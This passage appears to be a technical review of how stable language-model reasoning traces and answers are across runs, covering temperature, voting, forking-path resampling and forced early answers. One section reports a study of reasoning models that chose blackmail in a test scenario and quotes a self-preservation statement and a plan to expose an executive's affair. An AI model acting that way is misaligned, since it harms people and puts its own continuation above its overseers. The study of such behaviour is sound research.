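On GSM8K and StrategyQA, some models had almost the same trace similarity but very different answer agreement. On MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-2 differed widely on both scores.

| Benchmark | Model | Trace similarity | Answer agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.913 | 0.812 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.906 | 0.312 |
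| StrategyQA | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.865 | 0.623 |
| StrategyQA | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.858 | 0.287 |
| MMLU | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.903 | 0.938 |
| MMLU | Phi-2 | 0.758 | 0.455 |

The GSM8K rows seem to show similar traces with different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic, where one wrong digit changes the answer but barely affects BERTScore. However, the scores are averages, so they don't show whether pairs with different answers had less similar traces.

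Llama's average agreement of 0.287 on StrategyQA is too low to come only from switching between yes and no, although Şenol and colleagues take it as a sign that the model often did so. Among three yes-or-no answers, at least two must match, so agreement on a question can't be lower than one third. The program must therefore have found no clear yes or no in some of the runs. One reason could be that responses were cut off too early, since the limit for most of the hosted models was 256 tokens. On GSM8K, the program takes the last number when it finds no marked answer, so it would take an intermediate result from a truncated trace. Two truncated runs could then count as similar traces with different answers, even if both would have ended with the same one.

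Trace similarity was higher than answer agreement for every model. Şenol and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the traces is more stable than the exact answer. The comparison doesn't support this, because BERTScore without rescaling gives high values even to unrelated sentences, whereas answer agreement can fall to zero.

Three runs are enough to estimate averages over hundreds of questions, but not to judge individual questions. Chance agreement also differs between the datasets. StrategyQA answers are yes or no, so random guesses would match about half the time, and GPT-4o mini's agreement of 0.531 is close to chance. Its similar score of 0.567 on GSM8K is far above chance because the answers are numbers, which rarely match at random. The experiment used only one temperature, so it can't show whether answers and traces respond to temperature in the same way.

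### An earlier claim about stable answers and unstable reasoning

Şenol and colleagues credit Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, with showing that larger models can give consistent answers while their reasoning process is unstable. They present their own two scores as a way to measure this separation. The main experiments in the 2024 paper measure how often a model's answers are correct over many runs, but don't compare traces.

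For this purpose, Liu and colleagues introduced a generalised version of pass@k. If c of n runs on a problem are correct, the probability that at least a share τ of k runs drawn from them are correct is

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ_{j ≥ τk} C(c, j) · C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The final score averages this over all problems. With τ close to zero it is ordinary pass@k, and with τ = 1 all k runs must be correct. Liu and colleagues generated 48 runs per problem and set k to 16. The table shows some of their results on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and examination problems in English and Chinese. All figures are percentages.

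| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least half of 16 runs correct | All 16 runs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.8 | 41.9 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7 | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 40.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67.7 | 81.2 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 69.5 |

The last column is a demanding standard because a model that solves a problem in 95 percent of runs gets all sixteen right only 44 percent of the time. If R1 had an 81 percent chance on every problem, it would almost never get all sixteen right. Its actual score of 69.5 percent means that it solves most of these problems nearly every time, so its results are fairly stable. The 14-point gap between the last two columns comes from problems where it gets 8 to 15 runs right.

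These results show that answers often vary between runs, particularly for weaker models and on harder problems, but they can't show that reasoning varies when answers don't. The finding closest to the one Şenol and colleagues cite is that larger models weren't reliably more stable. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored about the same as the 32-billion-parameter version.

### Opposite answers from similar traces

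The best evidence that similar traces can end in different answers comes from factual questions. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave 200 questions to eight model configurations, including Claude and Gemini models with reasoning modes on and off. Each question came with a document containing a plausible but wrong answer, and the model could either accept that answer or rely on its own knowledge.

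The trace comparison used two prompts for questions about obscure subjects. In the first, the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and the user then mentioned a source that contradicted it. The second presented the question with a document containing the wrong claim, warned that the document might contain errors, and told the model to use its own knowledge. Both prompts told the model to reason before answering. In 71 pairs of responses, about a fifth of the total, the same model accepted the claim under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

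Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" from the traces, then compared them using embeddings. Average cosine similarity was 0.784 for pairs with opposite answers, 0.817 for pairs with the same answer, and 0.140 for traces on unrelated questions. Above the unrelated-trace baseline, opposite-answer pairs were 95 percent as similar as same-answer pairs. The difference between them was small but probably real (p = 0.010), and it also appeared in a measure of shared word sequences.

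In one example, the question was about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document called him a politician. Under both prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar. In the first trace, it then suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and accepted the claim. In the second, it noted that the claim didn't fit its knowledge, and rejected it. The similarity between the two traces was 0.916.

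The traces did differ in the sentence or two that gave the judgement. Most of each trace recited facts about the subject, which would not change with the decision. A single embedding of the whole trace gives the judgement little weight and may barely change when its meaning is reversed. The result is a good reason not to infer that answers agree because their traces are similar, but it is weaker evidence that the model reached its decision independently of the trace.

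Only GPT-4o showed a reliable gap between same-answer and opposite-answer traces. Its opposite-answer traces were less similar by 0.132, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.19. In five opposite-answer pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, GPT-4o stated specific facts, such as a place of birth, when its earlier answer was already in the conversation, but said it lacked specific knowledge when the prompt told it to use its own knowledge. The other seven configurations each contributed only 3 to 13 opposite-answer pairs, and four of them had gaps in the same direction, so GPT-4o may be less unusual than it looks.

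For models with a reasoning mode, Jeripity Venkata also compared the internal traces. On pairs with opposite answers, the traces had an average similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.787 for the explanations shown to the user. Most of the difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Explanations written after the reasoning can therefore vary less than the reasoning itself, at least for that model.

These flips came mostly from a change of context, since each pair compares responses to two different prompts and most of the models ran at temperature zero. Claude ran at T = 1 because its reasoning mode requires it, so chance may have caused some of its flips, but the study didn't rerun identical prompts to count them. Its figures therefore don't measure how similar two traces are when sampling alone leads to opposite answers. The experiment also covers only factual recall, whereas in a calculation an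 intermediate error usually changes the later steps too.

Jeripity Venkata contrasts these results with those of MATCHA, a 2025 study that reportedly found the reverse, that answers stayed the same while the reasoning changed. MATCHA also altered the input, using adversarial edits, so it isn't evidence about reruns either.

### How temperature affects the answer

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) looked at how often answers changed between independent runs. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo 187 questions about causes and 250 about whether an argument was valid. At temperature zero, answers to about 1 percent of questions changed between runs. Answers generally changed more often at higher temperatures, while average accuracy changed little, as in Renze and Guven's sweep.

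The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so temperature acted mainly on a single word such as "yes" or "valid". That word's median probability was above 99.5 percent, except for GPT-4o on the validity questions, where it was 93 percent. If only two answers are possible, the formula for temperature gives the share of pairs of answers that should disagree.

| Probability of the usual answer at T = 1 | Disagreement at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 1.5 |
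|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 1% | 13% | 26% |
| 0.995 | under 0.01% | 1% | 6% |

When a model writes a trace before answering, temperature also affects every token in the trace. A changed token may lead to a different calculation, or a later step may correct it, so the answer can vary more or less than this table suggests. A model might assign nearly all the probability to one answer after any given trace, yet reach different answers through different traces.

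Liu and colleagues varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time, and their results suggest that some models often correct errors introduced by sampling. The G-Pass@k scores of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the early reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview remained stable, but those of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct dropped sharply at unusual settings. Liu and colleagues think that long traces let a model recover from sampling errors. This explanation is reasonable for QwQ, but the two ordinary chat models were also stable.

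Changing the prompt can alter answers far more than rerunning it. At temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed its answer on 61 percent of the causal questions and 88 percent of the validity questions when Pawitan and Holmes asked it to think again carefully. GPT-4o changed its answer on 17 and 18 percent. A model that gives the same answer across reruns may therefore still change it when questioned.

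### Tendencies that persist across temperatures

Individual answers can vary between runs while a model's overall tendency stays the same. If a model chooses one side of a dilemma in 70 percent of runs, two runs will agree 58 percent of the time. Over 100 such dilemmas, the share of answers on that side will usually be within five percentage points of 70.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) measured a tendency of this kind in *GYROval*. Their benchmark asks models to choose between two defensible courses of action that reflect different cultural values. They tested twenty models, eleven of them also at a second temperature. The models' ranking held across temperatures, languages, topics and assigned roles, although their scores sometimes shifted by more than 20 percent of the scale. That figure covers all these changes together, so it doesn't show how far temperature alone moved the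 scores. The ranking could also stay the same if every model became more extreme, or if every model became less extreme.

Jeripity Venkata found another stable tendency by repeating part of the experiment with GPT-4o at T = 1. At both T = 0 and T = 1, 34 percent of responses neither accepted nor rejected the document. The correlation between the model's stated confidence and its decision hardly changed, from −0.726 at T = 0 to −0.735 at T = 1. Sampling may well have changed some individual answers without changing these overall figures much.

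### Do different temperatures solve different problems?

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, used far more runs than the other studies. They generated 1,024 traces per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, and one trace per question at temperature zero. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

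Average accuracy was almost the same at every temperature, but the set of problems a model solved at least once varied. Qwen3-4B solved 60.0 percent of the 30 AIME 2025 problems at least once in 1,024 runs at T = 0.6, and 73.3 percent, or four more problems, when the runs at all temperatures were combined. Across all models and benchmarks, pooling the temperatures raised the share of solved problems by an average of 7.3 percentage points. Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures.

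Part of this gain must come from pooling twelve times as many runs. Chance can also make a temperature look necessary when it isn't. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 runs on average, whatever the temperature. A set of 1,024 runs will then contain no correct trace 36 percent of the time, so about four of the twelve temperatures will seem unable to solve the problem. For the same reason, the temperature that works best will appear to differ from one hard problem to the next.

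In one example, the problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. At T = 0.7, two of 1,024 traces set sin(5x) equal to k/7 for the whole numbers k from −7 to 7 and counted the solutions correctly. At T = 0.9, no trace did this, and typical attempts guessed the number from a list of approximate crossing points. This is weak evidence that 0.7 is better for this problem, because both correct traces would fall at the same temperature half the time even if the two temperatures were equally good. It is better evidence that different traces can lead to different answers, because the successful traces used a method that the typical failures lacked.

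Wu and colleagues ran a control for the number of traces. They generated 13,312 traces per problem with Qwen3-4B at T = 0.7 and found no valid solutions to any additional AIME 2025 problems, while pooling traces across temperatures solved two more. Some of the extra runs produced correct final answers, but GPT-5, which checked the traces, judged the reasoning invalid. If the model could solve one of those two problems once in 1,000 runs at T = 0.7, the chance of 13,312 failures would be less than one in 500,000. With a success rate of one in 10,000, it would be about one in four. So temperature probably matters for some problems, but this control covers one model and one benchmark, and two problems are too few to show how common the effect is.

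The low temperatures added little. Wu and colleagues tried smaller sets of temperatures and could solve the same problems with fewer temperatures when they started with the highest. They therefore left out 0.1 to 0.3 in a version of the method that uses less compute.

High pass@k and high answer agreement are nearly opposite on such problems. A model that succeeds twice in 1,024 runs solves the problem according to pass@1,024, even though its usual answer is wrong. The rare success may help someone who can check every answer, but it almost certainly won't help a user who sees only one run.

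### Voting across varied traces

Self-consistency is a method for choosing among answers that vary across traces. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google introduced it in 2022, before reasoning models were common. The model generates several traces at a temperature above zero, and the system returns the most frequent final answer. The idea was that several valid lines of reasoning often lead to the correct answer, whereas mistakes tend to lead to many different answers.

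Voting over more runs makes the model's most common answer more likely to win. Suppose the correct answer appears in 60 percent of runs and a single wrong answer in the rest. A vote is right 68 percent of the time with five runs and about 90 percent of the time with 41. If the correct answer appears in only 40 percent of runs, a vote of 41 is right about 10 percent of the time.

A correct answer can win a vote with less than half of the runs if the errors are scattered. If 40 percent of runs are correct and the other 60 percent are divided evenly among six wrong answers, the correct answer will almost always win a large vote. If that 60 percent all give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer will almost always win. Single-run accuracy is 40 percent in both cases, so accuracy alone can't predict whether voting will help.

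Voting helps only when traces vary, because identical traces amount to one vote. In the earlier example, token A has probability 0.6 and ten equally likely endings, while token B has probability 0.4 and one ending. Suppose every ending gives a different answer. At T = 1, B's answer has a probability of 40 percent and each of A's answers has 6 percent, so B's answer wins the vote, even though greedy decoding would choose A. At T = 0.5, B's answer still leads, with 31 percent compared with about 7 percent for each of A's. At T = 0.1, B's answer has less than 2 percent and one of A's answers wins. Temperature can therefore change the result of a vote even with unlimited runs.

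On LiveMathBench, one reasoning model benefited from majority voting over sixteen sampled runs, which gives the correct answer whenever more than half of the runs are correct. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got at least half of its runs right on 81.2 percent of the problems, while its greedy accuracy was only 67.7 percent. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed no such gain. It got at least half of its runs right on 47.3 percent of the problems, and its greedy accuracy was 51.7 percent. Some of the distilled model's advantage under sampling may come from avoiding the repetitive loops that greedy decoding can produce.

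Voting fails when varied traces share an error. Runs can differ in wording, order and even method, yet all misread the same condition in the question. More runs then make the wrong answer look more certain. This can happen even with independent samples if the model gives most of its probability to the same mistake. Runs can also share an error and still give different answers. In the AIME example from *From Noise to Diversity*, six of the sixteen ordinary runs shared a false assumption, but no two runs gave the same answer, so voting could not select one.

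The more efficient method of Wu and colleagues stops generating traces for a question once the same answer makes up at least 80 percent of the answers at every temperature, on the assumption that such questions are easy. On MATH500, this cut Qwen3-8B's computation by 54 percent without reducing the number of problems it solved. On Hi-ToM, a test of reasoning about beliefs, however, the share of questions that Qwen3-1.7B solved at least once fell from 55 to 42 percent. Leaving out the lowest temperatures may explain some of the loss, but most of it probably comes from questions where runs at every temperature agreed on a wrong answer before any run had found the right one.

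Voting cannot identify a correct trace that appears only twice in 1,024 runs, and the model's uncertainty doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues found that correct traces had lower average entropy than incorrect ones on an easy problem, but not reliably on a hard problem with two correct traces. A filter that discards uncertain traces could therefore discard the correct ones too.

Reasoning models get some of the benefit of voting within a single trace, by checking results and trying alternatives before they answer. Liu and colleagues compared this with voting across several traces. They sampled traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct until it had used as many tokens as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size, and chose the answer by vote. Voting made Qwen2.5 somewhat more accurate and stable, but it remained far behind QwQ.

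## When in a trace the outcome is decided

Comparing finished runs shows only how often their answers differ, while resampling can locate where in a trace the difference arises. An experimenter cuts a finished trace at a chosen token or sentence, gives the model the prompt and everything before the cut, and generates many continuations. The share of continuations that reach each final answer estimates the probability of that answer at the cut. Repeating this at cuts along the trace gives a curve of each answer's estimated probability.

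The table shows invented curves for three traces that all end with the answer "8". Each figure is the percentage of continuations that give that answer.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fork | 50 | 51 | 49 | 97 | 100 |
| Gradual drift | 50 | 62 | 75 | 88 | 100 |
| Early commitment | 96 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

At a sudden fork, one step largely determines the final answer. In a gradual drift, many steps each make that answer a little more likely. After an early commitment, resampling the rest of the trace from any later point nearly always gives the same answer.

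Each point on a curve is an average over the tokens that could come next. Suppose the next token is a 60–40 choice, and the answer is "8" in 90 percent of continuations after the first option and 15 percent after the second. Before the choice, the share of "8" is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 15 = 60 percent. The choice then raises the share by 30 points or lowers it by 45, and these changes cancel out on average. Any single curve still has to reach 100 percent for the answer its trace gives, so only the timing and shape of the rise are informative.

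The outcome distribution can be narrow before the model has the answer. If a model multiplies two long numbers correctly in 99 percent of runs, nearly all continuations agree before it has written a digit, even though it may need every line of working. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about steps that leave the curve flat. A second test is to cut the trace and force the model to answer immediately.

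| Situation at the cut | New continuations | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model still has to do a calculation it can do reliably | Nearly all agree | Often wrong |
| The model can already give its answer | Nearly all agree | The same answer |
| The route is still open | Split between answers | Unreliable |

The first row is consistent with reasoning that follows a fixed route, and the second with an answer that no longer depends on the trace. Resampling alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

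### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced the token-by-token version of this method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model first wrote one base trace for each question. At every token, they listed up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, substituted each one for the original, and generated 30 continuations. A second model extracted the final answers. They then weighted the alternatives by their probabilities to get the outcome distribution at that token. Analysing one trace took about a million tokens and cost about two dollars.

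For one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34. At that token the trace falsely named Mia Sara as the American actress born on June 19, 1972, and nearly all the probability moved to her name. The next step contained another false statement, but the outcome was already settled.

Other forks came in less obvious places. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gave the correct answer, 8.9. It then assigned a probability of 54 percent to 9 as the next digit and 29 percent to 8, and the trace continued with 9.8, presumably because that is the familiar figure for gravity on Earth. In an arithmetic problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the trace continued with an opening parenthesis and $504 if it continued with "by". These amounts differ by a factor of seven, so the choice probably affected a conversion between days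 and weeks.

To find such jumps automatically, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far each distribution was from the one at the start of the trace, then tested whether a model with abrupt changes fitted the resulting series better than one without. They also estimated a survival rate, the probability of sampling the whole trace without picking an alternative that greatly changes the outcome. If hₜ is the total probability of such alternatives at token t, the survival rate is

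S = Πₜ (1 − hₜ)

The formula printed in the paper is slightly different, but its values would rise over a trace, whereas the reported rates fall. For a question with two possible answers, the paper's threshold for a large change corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points.

| Task | Traces with an abrupt change | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin flip | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
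| Mathematics, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Short stories | 7% | 0.27 |

Survival rates can be low even when no single token is risky. With a risk of half a percent per token, the chance of getting through 300 tokens is only 22 percent.

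However, the two columns are hard to reconcile. None of the coin-flip traces had an abrupt change, and Bigelow and colleagues report that most traces without one strongly favored a single answer throughout. But if four runs in five include a token that lowers that answer's share by at least 42 points, its share at the start can be at most about 66 percent.

Noise may explain the conflict. With 30 continuations, an estimated share of 50 percent has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The published formula also weights each continuation by its probability, although sampling already makes probable continuations more common. If two continuations had log-probabilities that differed by 5, the more probable one would count about 150 times as much, so a few continuations could dominate the estimate.

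### What a thousand continuations show

To test how much of the movement in these curves was noise, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 continuations for each alternative at every token of two traces, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct at T = 1. They report the results in *Forking Fast*, which presents a faster version of the method. Curves that looked jagged with 20 continuations became smooth, apart from sharp changes at a few tokens. The difference between independent estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected if chance were the only source of noise. Most small jumps in a curve from 20 or 30 continuations are therefore probably not forks.

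The larger data set covers 100 multiple-choice questions, with 200 continuations at every token for Llama and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. The experiments used almost 1.8 billion tokens. The analysis of larger forks covers 35 questions where the answer distribution jumped by at least 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 where it jumped by at least 0.20. With two possible answers, a jump of 0.20 means that one answer's share changes by 20 percentage points. Most traces therefore seem to contain no large single-step change, at least for small models on multiple-choice questions.

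To reduce computation, the new method first finds the abrupt changes and then averages neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the smoothed curve is about as accurate as an unsmoothed one from 100. At the largest forks, however, smoothing is slightly less accurate than the raw data. Spacing the cuts further apart also reduces accuracy most near forks. With 30 continuations, the average error there rises from 0.07 with cuts four tokens apart to 0.16 with cuts sixteen apart, and the analysis then effectively misses the fork.

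### Uncertain tokens and forking tokens

An answer's share can jump sharply along the trace as written only at a token the model was uncertain about. If the chosen token had probability p, it can't change any answer's share by more than 1 − p, because the share before the choice is an average over all possible next tokens, with the chosen token weighted by p. A token with 99 percent probability can move a share by at most one percentage point. The physics example fits this rule: the top two digits had probabilities of 54 and 29 percent, so the entropy at that step was at least 0.99 nats.

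A token that a trace did not take could have reversed the answer, even if its probability was only 5 percent and the chosen token had the other 95 percent. The entropy of that choice is only 0.20, well below the 0.672 cutoff for the most uncertain fifth of tokens in the data that Wang, Yu and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B. A search limited to the most uncertain tokens would therefore miss that choice.

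Most uncertain tokens aren't forks. At the rate found for Qwen3-8B, a thousand-token trace contains about 200 tokens at least as uncertain as a 60–40 choice, while the analysis of GPT-3.5 found no abrupt change in most traces on six of the seven tasks. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Zhou and colleagues' earlier result also fits this explanation, since cutting traces at the largest jumps in entropy led to only moderately more distinct answers than cutting them elsewhere. Measuring entropy takes little compute and can identify candidate forks, but only resampling can confirm them.

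### Removing an idea from a trace

Tokens are often too small a unit for questions about reasoning, so Macar and colleagues resampled whole sentences. They generated 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and 100 continuations for each sentence. The importance of a sentence Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

Here A is the outcome when the sentence stays, and A′ is the outcome when the model writes a replacement Tᵢ with a different meaning. A replacement counts as different if the similarity between its embedding and the original sentence's is below the median. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), measures how far distribution p is from distribution q, in nats.

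Suppose 80 percent of continuations end in blackmail with the sentence in place, and 50 percent do after its replacement. The importance of the sentence is then

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.235 + 0.458 ≈ 0.22 nats

The order of the two distributions matters. The same shares in the reverse order would give 0.19.

This measure can underestimate a sentence's role, because the model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it returned and counted the removals needed before it stopped returning. They call this count the sentence's resilience. If an idea returns with probability r after each removal, the average resilience is 1/(1 − r), so an average of 4 corresponds to a 75 percent chance of return.

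Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, taking about 1 to 4 interventions to remove. Statements of a plan were harder to remove.

They then recalculated importance using only the continuations in which the idea never returned. On this stricter measure, self-preservation scored about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. When two outcomes are about equally likely, that corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Chance alone would make two sets of 100 continuations differ by about 0.01 nats on average, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

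Planning sentences scored higher, but the stricter measure would make them look influential even if they only recorded a decision. One of them proposes an email warning an executive that his affair will come to light. A trace in which nothing like this ever appears is very unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the change of course, so selecting such traces comes close to selecting the outcome.

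If a model writes an idea again after it has been removed from the trace, that is some evidence that the model's reasoning takes the same route in every run. The prompt and the earlier text must make the idea likely, whatever the exact wording, so separate runs might reach it in different sentences. But the experiment keeps all the text before the cut, and a model with several possible routes would also return to an idea once it was well along one of them. A better test would be to count how often the idea appears in new runs that start from the prompt alone. The idea could also return because the model is justifying a decision it has already made.

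Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences into traces to test their effect on the outcome. These sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives to blackmail. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had little effect. Sentences that the model had generated at the point of insertion, selected for the same kind of meaning, had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

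In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the following text 24.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.4 percent for sentences the model wrote. A model has no record of who wrote the text before it, so the difference must come from the content and wording of the sentences. If an experimenter changes a step by hand and the answer stays the same, the answer could still depend on the trace, because the model may have treated the edit as out of place and corrected it.

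### Influences that build up gradually

Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B screens job candidates, using many traces and only a few continuations from each. The model had to decide whether to interview someone for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, with an average of 46 percent in favour of an interview.

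They generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, 16,000 in all, and a single continuation from every sentence. One continuation says almost nothing about one sentence. But after grouping similar sentences, they could average over many traces and estimate the effect of each group as

Effect(C) = average over sentences sᵢ in C of [ p(yes | text up to sᵢ) − p(yes | text up to sᵢ₋₁) ]

Sentences that called the candidate overqualified made rejection much more likely. Mentioning strengths unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often counted against the candidate too. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 percent of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A method that only correlated sentences with answers would have ranked it among the most important sentences.

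The names altered which sentences the model wrote. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common for Black women than for White men, with a correlation of 0.25 between a sentence group's effect and the difference in its frequency. In a separate regression, the presence of these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. That analysis did not alter any traces, so it can't establish that the sentences caused the decisions. Still, the model plausibly has several lines of argument and uses each slightly more or less often depending on the input.

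Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved the openings of hinted traces into prompts without the hint. They used one trace for each of 40 questions where the hint made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. They lengthened the opening one sentence at a time and generated 100 continuations at each length. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually instead of jumping at any one sentence.

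They conclude that the hint biases many small decisions and call this "nudged reasoning". But they chose traces that ended in the hinted answer, and the share of a trace's final answer has to rise over the trace, whatever produced that answer. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful comparison. The full set of traces provides better evidence. In it, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often with a hint, and that word often precedes a correction.

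### Insights, wrong turns and lucky guesses

On harder problems, the curves are often far from smooth. Bachmann and colleagues estimated the probability of a correct answer, which they call the potential, from 128 continuations at each cut. They generated 128 traces for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and kept the correct ones from problems the model didn't always solve. The table shows how often the curves had certain features.

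| Model | No substantial fall | Sharp drop | Sharp rise | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |

Some sharp rises in potential coincide with a recognisable insight. In one trace by Qwen2.5-7B, the potential fell during an unproductive approach. It then rose at the step that identified the problem as symmetrical in x and y, and again at the step that found the root of a cubic equation. Other rises came at steps that looked trivial. The sharp drops show that even a trace with a correct answer can pass through a stage where most continuations would fail.

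These results are compatible with a proof in the same paper that the average potential of correct traces never falls. Traces with a high potential at a given point are more likely to end correctly, so selecting correct traces favours those whose curves rise. The proof applies to the average and does not limit how far a single curve can fall.

When the chance of success rose only at the very end of a trace, the model had usually guessed. In such a trace, the chance stays close to zero until the model writes down an answer that happens to be right. The reasoning didn't lead to that answer, and the model hadn't settled on it early either, because other continuations gave different answers. Bachmann and colleagues found that such guesses considerably inflate pass@k for the two Qwen2.5 models.

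### How early a model can give its answer

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, used the forced-answer test on four reasoning models. They divided each correct trace into steps, cut it after the first step, made the model stop reasoning and answer, and repeated this after every later step. If k* is the first step after which the forced answer is correct and the trace has N steps, its redundancy is

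ρ = 1 − k*/N

Three traces were generated per problem at T = 0.7. The table shows results on MATH-500, which has five difficulty levels. The last column is the average standard deviation between correct traces on the same problem.

| Model | Steps per trace | Median k* | Redundancy | Redundancy, hardest level | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3 | 2 | 69.0% | 58.9% | 8.9 points |
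| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 1 | 91.0% | 84.7% | 2.6 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.4 | 5 | 61.3% | 46.1% | 11.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 61.6 | 1 | 90.9% | 82.6% | 4.1 points |

QwQ and Qwen3 could answer correctly after a single step on at least half of their correct traces. But the test starts after the first step, so it doesn't show whether these models could have answered with no trace. If they could, the problems were too easy to show whether a trace matters. On the hardest level, the average k* was between 16 and 32 steps, so the models needed a substantial part of the trace.

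The definition also tends to produce high redundancy because the first correct answer counts even if later forced answers are wrong. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly at each cut, independently of the others. Its first correct guess would come at about step five on average, which gives a redundancy of 89 percent in a trace of 46 steps. Real guesses at neighbouring cuts are probably correlated, which would weaken this effect. Requiring the answer to stay correct at all later cuts would largely remove it.

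The small spread across runs suggests that redundancy depends more on the model and problem than on which trace was sampled. It is weaker evidence that the answer is decided at the same point in each run. For example, if k* is 1 in both a 20-step trace and a 60-step trace, their redundancies are 95 and 98 percent, however different the traces are. The figures also cover only problems with at least two correct traces out of three, which excludes the problems where runs differed most.

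When GPT-4o mini answered from the same partial traces, redundancy on MATH-500 fell from 90.9 to 31.0 percent for Qwen3, but only from 69.0 to 58.2 percent for DeepSeek-R1. If Qwen3's opening steps had stated the answer, GPT-4o mini could have copied it. Qwen3 must therefore often have derived the answer from the problem and a partial trace that did not yet state it.

Zhai and colleagues argue that models continue after they can already answer because training rewards correct answers regardless of length. They offer a proof that under such a reward, no policy that stops after a finite average time can be best. The proof has a gap, because in their formal setup a solution needs K successful steps and each attempt succeeds with probability p. A policy that stops after K successes therefore always solves the problem, in K/p attempts on average. The result does hold if the model can't tell whether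 it has succeeded, because one more attempt might then always help. That uncertainty would explain repeated checking better than it would explain idle text.

### Traces that continue after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the answer in the model's intermediate activations instead of generating new text. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to those activations to get a probability for each token. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer's probability was above 0.3 at the end of a step, then checked whether the answer had appeared in the written trace by that step.

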